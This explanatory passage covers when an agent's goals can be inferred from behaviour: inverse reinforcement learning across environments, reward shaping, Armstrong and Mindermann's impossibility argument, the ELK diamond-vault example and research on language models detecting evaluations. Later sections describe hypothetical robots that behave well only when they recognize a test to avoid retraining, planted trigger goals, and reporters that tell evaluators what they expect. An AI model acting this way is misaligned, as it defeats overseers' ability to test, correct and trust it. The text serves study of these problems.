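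Observers can rarely change how patient an agent is, but a deadline can serve the same purpose. If the robot has two steps left and the observer knows what it receives at the end, its last choice shows which action it prefers in each room. The choice before that shows which room it would rather be in. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which an observer who knows the deadline can identify rewards from one environment, provided the rewards do not change over time.

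### Environments that add nothing

Let the two states now be dry and wet weather, and let the actions be going outdoors and staying in. The robot's behaviour shows how much it prefers one action to the other in each kind of weather, but not whether it prefers dry days to wet ones, because its actions don't affect the weather. Moving the robot to a rainier country does not help, because the matrix has rank 2 however the two climates differ. Adding more climates would not solve the problem either, but using a simulator in which the robot could choose the weather would.

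Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous state variables, which evolve independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. In one test, a random wind pushed agents around a grid world. Observing agents under more wind patterns narrowed the set of possible reward functions, but only up to four patterns. The reward function remained unidentified, but any reward function that fitted the agents' behaviour under those four patterns also led to the best policy under new ones. Predicting the best policy in a new environment therefore doesn't require identifying the reward function, as long as the new environment varies only in ways that the old ones have already covered.

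A second environment can also fail to identify the rewards by coincidence. Suppose attempts to move between rooms A and B succeed half the time in the first environment. In the second, they succeed 70% of the time, but the robot also drifts into the other room in 10% of its attempts to stay. If the rewards are 0 for staying in A, −1 for trying to leave A, 2 for staying in B and 3 for trying to leave B, the robot chooses to stay and to move equally often in both environments. An observer could not tell it from a robot with no reward, although both actions work differently in the second environment. Almost any other drift rate would remove this ambiguity. Rates close to 10% are still a practical problem, because small errors in the estimated probabilities then cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Rolland and colleagues give a test of whether the rank condition holds despite such errors.

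Exact ties seem to be rare when environments differ at random. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough for the agent's moves to go astray 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

Assumptions about the reward function can make up for too little variety among the environments. Rolland and colleagues also modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, capital and investment, the same two environments identified all three weights exactly.

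### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour in any environment. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole run, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left, which the agent cannot influence. Engineers use this to speed up training, for example by paying a robot for each step towards a dock and charging it for each step away.

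The second reward function for rooms A and B comes from applying potential shaping to a reward of zero, with a potential of 0 in A and −2 in B. Shaping should not affect behaviour in any environment, yet the jammed door changed what the robot did.

This happens because the table attached rewards to actions, so a robot that tried to leave A lost 1 even if the door jammed. Suppose instead that the reward depends on where the robot ends up, so that a failed attempt to leave A loses nothing and a failed attempt to leave B earns 1, the same as staying. The robot then chooses evenly with the jammed door too, and with any other door. If rewards may depend on the next state, no change of dynamics can reveal shaping terms. Changing the discount factor still can, because the terms then no longer cancel.

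An observer who sees the robot choose evenly with both doors must therefore assume that its rewards depend only on the state and action before concluding that it has no preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this assumption may or may not be warranted. Under the stronger assumption that the reward depends only on the room, seeing the robot choose evenly in the original building is enough to show that both rooms give the same reward.

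Recent work has extended the theory without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, and finds that a single environment determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to its values in situations the agent never meets. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the single-environment result dates back to 2002 work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by preferring reward functions with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere.

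### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues classify types of data by which changes to the reward function leave the data unchanged. Besides shaping, the most important such change is redistribution, which alters the rewards for reaching different next states but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads equally often to two states, rewards of 1 and 1 for reaching them have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0. The table assumes unlimited data from one environment and lets rewards depend on the next state.

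| Data | Changes that remain undetected |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The policy of an agent that sometimes chooses worse actions, in a known way | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes to steps that never occur |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of runs | Changes to impossible steps |

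Skalse and colleagues assume that people misjudge two runs more often when the runs are close in value. Under this assumption, the error rate indicates how large the difference in value is, whereas comparisons without errors show only which run is better. This advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the errors following the assumed formula exactly.

Redistribution is harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose the two states above give rewards of 1 + x and 1 − x. If both are equally likely, the average is 1 for every x. If the first becomes nine times as likely as the second, the average is 1 + 0.8x, which could be any number depending on x. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a method cannot detect redistribution, the reward it learns may imply any value for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. They therefore suggest combining data from several environments.

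### Choosing the environments

If the observer can design the environments, a few may be enough to infer the rewards. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set every transition probability and see the agent's full policy each time. Rewards depend only on the state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, as in a knockout tournament, until the best state is left. A second tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the other two.

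One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough.

No real experimenter has that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which the experimenter can only move walls. In one example, an agent heads for square x and passes through square y whenever that adds no extra steps. It might value only x, or also value y a little. The agent's behaviour after the walls are moved shows that y is rewarding. A further layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which indicates how the two rewards compare.

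In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. When several mazes can be used, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to guarantee eliminating as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that the number of mazes this needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

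Eliminating as many reward functions as possible can waste effort on differences that never affect behaviour. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. The learner keeps a probability for each possible reward function. For every available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret, then asks a human expert to demonstrate the task in the environment where that policy's expected regret is highest. Like the adversaries that train agents on high-regret mazes, this method avoids impossible environments.

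In one example, Kleine Buening and colleagues use mazes with three goal squares and some squares of lava. An expert always walks to the nearest goal, so any number of demonstrations in the first maze would reveal only that goal. After demonstrations in three chosen mazes, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. They consider domain randomization too wasteful for learning from demonstrations, because each one takes a person's time, whereas a simulated agent can practise in thousands of random environments.

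Two papers from 2026 develop the idea. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. A reward function learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback, so the choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, the learner is a player, and each strategy it adopts creates a new environment for its opponent. The learner tries to infer only as much about the opponent's rewards as its own strategy requires.

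### One reward from varied demonstrators

Demonstrators can differ within a single environment. Suppose one person steers the robot to docks along the left wall and another along the right. A reward for keeping left would fit the first person's demonstrations, but only a reward for docks fits both. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies this reasoning by requiring a single reward function to fit varied demonstrations, similar to the invariance penalties used for classifiers. It reports that the resulting rewards transfer well to new settings. The approach can remove a demonstrator's habits from the reward, but it cannot remove shaping terms if everyone acts in the same environment, because a shaped reward explains all the demonstrations as well as the unshaped one does.

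*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes a similar argument about the reward models used to train language models on human feedback. It divides an answer's features into those that determine the reward and those that are spurious, and proves that a representation can isolate the reward-determining features if the environments change only the spurious ones. The relation between the reward-determining features and the reward must stay the same in every environment, much as invariant causal prediction requires the label's equation to stay fixed. This condition would fail if raters in one environment started to reward long answers for their length.

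### Language models

Researchers can also treat a language model as the agent. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, training a model to copy example answers is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning on this process, and then recovers a reward for each token from the trained model.

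Summing the formula from the start of this section over a complete answer, without discounting, cancels all the V terms except the prompt's. So if a model gives one answer four times as often as another to the same prompt, the total rewards inferred for them differ by λ log 4, or about 1.4λ. But the probabilities do not determine how the reward is divided among the tokens, or how answers to different prompts compare. *Beyond Imitation* chooses a baseline to fix the division among tokens.

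More prompts do not solve this, because they change only the starting state. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so a model that only writes has a single environment for the purposes of the rank condition. If a model uses tools or talks to people, an observer can create different environments by changing how those tools or people respond to the same message.

*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to audit language models after training on human feedback. It reconstructs the objective a model appears to have learned as a separate reward network, then searches this network for features that correspond to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Such a network can assign a high reward to a phrase merely because of how it divides the total reward among the tokens. An auditor should therefore check that a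 suspicious feature also changes the total reward of complete answers to the same prompt.

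## Goals that no feasible intervention can separate

Adding environments narrows the list of candidate goals only if the candidates call for different behaviour in some environment and the observer can use that environment. This can fail in four ways. The candidates may call for the same behaviour in every possible environment. A law of nature or the agent's construction may link them so that no intervention can separate them. An environment that would separate them may be possible, but nobody can build it or tell what the right behaviour in it would be. Or the agent may recognize the environment as a test and change its behaviour.

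### The same behaviour everywhere

Candidate goals that always require the same behaviour may be the same goal. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential shaping does not give a reward-maximizing robot a new goal.

It is harder to say whether two goals differ when the observer does not know how well the agent pursues them. A robot that always chooses a dock over a lamp fits three descriptions:

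| How the robot chooses | Reward for the dock | Reward for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| It picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| It picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| It drives to docks whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the robot would be better off with lamps but gets it wrong every time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we ascribe beliefs and goals to a system to predict it, which he calls the intentional stance. All three descriptions give the same predictions, so someone who only wants to predict the robot can use any of them. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that people also ascribe preferences to satisfy them. Someone who wants to help the robot should bring it docks in the first case and lamps in the second, and in the third it makes no difference. A helper therefore has to treat the three as different goals, although behaviour alone can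 never show which is right.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, apply this reasoning to people, whose many biases make it unsafe to assume that they maximize anything. They split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. Their argument has five steps:

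1. Assume that the observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then adds nothing.
2. Every reward function fits this policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.
3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be. The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying p to R is a short operation that turns any fitting pair into π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Other short operations turn π into a planner that ignores reward, paired with zero reward, or into a planner that maximizes immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both signs in the second pair gives a third.
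4. Reversing signs also works on the right pair. Let −p be the planner that does for any reward function what p would do for its opposite. If (p, R) fits, then (−p, −R) fits too, and it is about equally simple.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking of an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to give the size of each such error, whereas the absurd pairs need no such list.

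An observer who prefers simple explanations will therefore choose an absurd pair, or at best be unable to tell the right reward function from its opposite.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the result. Suppose a helper must bring either a dock or a lamp, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and nothing rules out any reward function. The wrong choice can yield 2 less reward than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that the worst-case loss is always at least half the largest possible loss.

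### Objections to the argument

The third and fourth steps hold for any programming language that can express the operations briefly, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fifth is a conjecture. Critics reply that human behaviour is very complex, and that the shortest program for it may well work by applying a realistic planner to a realistic reward function. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have tried for thousands of years to derive a theory of human rationality and have not found a simple one. This is weak evidence, because a short program can be very hard to find.

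Even if the critics are right, the pair with reversed signs remains a candidate. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program length halves a pair's probability. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the right pair is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as its reverse, but this advantage depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic search operation finds the smallest value, the reversed pair could be shorter. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some artificial languages make the right pair the simplest of all.

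Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, but they could also choose an absurd division in which a single law states that exactly this history happens. If they can reject that law on grounds of simplicity, we should be able to reject absurd planners on the same grounds. The cases differ because physicists mainly want laws that predict the results of new experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the result of every possible experiment on the person's behaviour, and the planner-reward pairs that fit those results still attribute different goals to the person.

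Other definitions of simplicity do not help much. Penalizing slow programs does not rule out the planner that ignores reward, since it runs as fast as the policy itself. *Reward learning summary* proposes scoring each planner by how much reward it would earn on a randomly chosen reward function. The planner that minimizes reward would score very badly, but a perfectly rational planner would score very well. The rational planner fits any behaviour if the reward is for doing whatever the person does, which would imply that the person never makes a mistake.

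*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* raises the worry that the result is only theoretical, because people can usually tell what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people's judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone.

### Goals tied by nature or by the agent's build

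Suppose one robot collects whichever stone in a room is hardest to accelerate, and another collects whichever stone gravity pulls hardest. Resistance to acceleration and gravitational pull are different properties, but physicists have found them to be proportional in every experiment so far. The two robots would therefore pick the same stone in any room, and an environment that separated their goals would need different laws of physics.

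Two goals can also be inseparable because of the agent's senses. A frog snaps at passing flies, and it may snap just as readily at a pellet from an air gun. Its goal could be to catch flies or to catch any small dark moving thing. The pellet can't separate these goals if the frog's eyes respond to pellets and flies in the same way, because a frog that wants flies will snap at the pellet by mistake, while one that wants small dark moving things will do so on purpose. Similarly, the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor could be aiming for a warm room but misreading the temperature.

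The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a version of this puzzle famous as the disjunction problem. If an inner state of the frog represents whatever causes it, and flies and pellets both cause it, then it represents "fly or pellet" and the frog can never be wrong. Any theory that explains representation by causes therefore needs a principled way to exclude the wrong causes, as *Teleological Functionalism* (1997) observes.

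Teleosemantics looks for that principle in biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the most common version, in which a trait's function is what natural selection favoured it for. This allows for error. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands were selected for doing so. Similarly, a frog's inner state can represent food even when a pellet triggers it.

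Fodor objected that selection does not settle the matter either. If the small dark things around the frog's ancestors were nearly always flies, then "snapping at flies" and "snapping at small dark things" explain equally well why the habit spread. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about the answer. Ruth Millikan's answer is food, because that is what made the snapping useful to the frog. Karen Neander chooses something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to that. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that the existing accounts all fail and offers another, based on explanation. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers assumed that nobody had solved the disjunction problem, while the author thought there had been real progress.

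### Environments that nobody can build

A goal can depend on an event that has not happened yet. A robot that goes to docks until 2050 and to lamps afterwards will pass every test before 2050 unless it is misled about the date. Engineers can set its clock forward, which will expose the goal if the robot relies on the clock, but not if it also checks the date in ways that they cannot fake.

Some events are impossible to fake in practice. Suppose that the robot switches to lamps when someone shows it the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. It can check them by multiplying, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. But if the number is well chosen, no known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Showing the robot the factors would separate the two goals, but the engineers have no practical way to find them.

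The result about ambiguous training environments in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies to both robots, but it does not imply that such goals are likely. Ordinary training gives a robot no reason to care about the factors of a number, so the main concern is that someone might plant the goal deliberately. That person could have made the number by multiplying two primes, and so would know its factors.

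### Environments that nobody can score

Sometimes people can easily imagine an environment that would separate the goals, and it may even occur, but they cannot tell which behaviour in it is correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the example of a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. But the forecast may look good because the actions tamper with the camera.

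The predictor must have some internal information about the tampering, or it could not forecast the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They consider training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

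| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows correctly, and the two reporters give the same answers on them, so their training loss is the same. If the third row gets into the training data, people will label it "yes", and training will penalize the direct translator for its correct answer. Better cameras or better-informed labellers would catch more cases, but a reporter could then learn to simulate the better-informed people.

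*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two theorems about this. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent instead of an honest one. The second theorem assumes that training is no more likely to produce one agent than another that performs equally well. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others, so the practical problem is to find out which kind they tend to produce, or to change them so that they produce the honest kind.

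Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator uses only what is visible. A reporter can defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary a great deal but carry no more information about the diamond than a human simulator's.

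### Environments that the agent recognizes as tests

Suppose a robot wants lamps and expects engineers to retrain any robot that drives to a stray one. Engineers put it in a test room with a dark dock and a stray lamp. If the robot took this for an ordinary room, it would drive to the lamp, and the engineers could tell that it wanted lamps rather than the dock. But if it recognizes the test, it will drive to the dock so that it can keep getting lamps later, just as a robot that wanted to reach the dock would.

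The robot can hide its goal even if it sometimes fails to recognize a test. If it mistakes 1% of tests for ordinary use, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without giving itself away. If it mistakes 10% of them, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. The robot could improve its odds by going for lamps only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, but it would then pass up many lamps.

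Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it with 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models whether each record came from a test. For each of six models, they chose the wordings that worked best on a fifth of the data, up to five from a list of 20 questions. A record's score is the share of questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

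The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. For each of the three companies with closed models in the test, the newest model did best, so later models may do better still. Li and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in that earlier study did worse than a simple human baseline.

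These figures depend on how researchers collect the records. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use records produced by each of the six. Which model wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none because all the records came from real use. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's records the most natural, by 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect remained when the judging model rewrote the last part of each conversation.

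Asking a model directly probably overstates what it notices unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. They assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested gives a lower limit. They cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam made such remarks in evaluations and in real use, and reports similar rates except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions). It acknowledges that a model that does not mention a test may still have recognized it.

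Recognizing a test is also different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and responding to outside attempts to control that awareness can diverge substantially. But there is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning, so part of their good behaviour was a response to the test.

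### Looking inside the agent

Examining the mechanism that produces a behaviour can sometimes distinguish between two goals that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she thought she would probably win, so she wants the money. If she judged them from Bob's confident manner, she thought she would probably lose, so she wants Bob to win. Her call fits both explanations, but a program that estimated her chances from the cards would look different from one that used Bob's manner.

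Inspecting the mechanism works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program stand for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" may represent something else, and a brain has no labels. The observer therefore has to solve the problem of the frog first.

*Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that would extract a goal from an agent's code. The program looks for one component that turns a history of events into a number and another that uses this component to choose actions. If it can verify that the agent works this way, it returns the first component as the reward function. No program can carry out this check on all possible code, and this one would find nothing in a human brain. The conditions also do not require the second component to seek high numbers, so the program could return a cost that the agent minimizes, and someone would still have to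 decide that the agent wants less of it.

Researchers have made more progress on detecting whether a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, on six models. In every model, the best probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing or strengthening such a signal changed a model's safety-relevant behavior. In a structural equation model, changing the signal means intervening on the agent's own equation for "this is a test". This could turn a recognized test back into a separating environment, if the signal represents tests and the intervention changes nothing else.

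### Training history, simplicity and normative assumptions

On a teleosemantic account, an agent's goal depends on its training history, much as a trait's function depends on natural selection. The engineers rewarded the robot for reaching docks, so reaching docks is its function, and a trip to a stray lamp is a malfunction. But the engineers want to predict what the robot will do next, and calling the trip a malfunction does not help. The same reasoning would make the coin the goal of the CoinRun agents, even though they ran past it. A complete training record is more useful for showing which features never varied separately, and so which candidate goals it cannot distinguish.

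Simplicity can help predict which of two tied goals an agent has learned, if training tends to find simple rules and the observer measures simplicity in a way that suits the network. In the maze experiments with cheese and a dish, the number of input channels for each object affected which one the agent learned to pursue, and a plain English description would not have revealed this. A preference for simplicity may also favour the wrong candidate. For example, simulating a person could take a simpler program than translating everything the predictor has inferred.

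The remaining option is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is used to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. "People usually try to get what they want" is enough to reject the planner that picks the lowest reward, but separating biases from preferences takes much more. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* claims that no simple definition can do it without relying on human judgement, and warns that programmers who correct an "error" in such a system are often adding their own preferences. Human judgement also varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational. People who accept a normative assumption can use it to settle on an explanation,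 but they cannot confirm the assumption by observing behaviour.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer can ignore the difference between two goals that diverge only where the agent will never act. This applies to the two robots that collect stones, and to the robot with the 600-digit number if nobody has the factors or will ever find them. But the observer has to know where the agent will act, which is a fact about the world, not about the agent's goal. For example, the robot that changes its goal in 2050 is harmless only if the engineers retire it before then.

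If the goals rarely diverge, the harm depends on how often they do and how much is at stake. A robot that makes 1,000 choices a day, with the goals diverging in one choice in a million, will face such a choice about every three years. This hardly matters if the result is a wasted trip to a lamp, but it could matter a great deal if the robot handles explosives.

Whether the ambiguity matters also depends on what the observer wants to do. Someone who only needs to predict a person's behaviour can use either (p, R) or (−p, −R). But a machine built to satisfy the person's wishes will act on the reward function without the person's planner, so it will take opposite actions depending on whether it uses R or −R.

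The ambiguity does the most harm when the agent's own choices make cases that separate the goals more likely. A robot that behaves well only in tests will diverge from the intended goal in ordinary use, where it spends most of its time. In the vault, random actions might very rarely produce faked pictures, but the system searches many action sequences for one that will look good on camera. If the reporter is a human simulator, a successful fake gets the same approval as a safe diamond, and the search may find the fake first.
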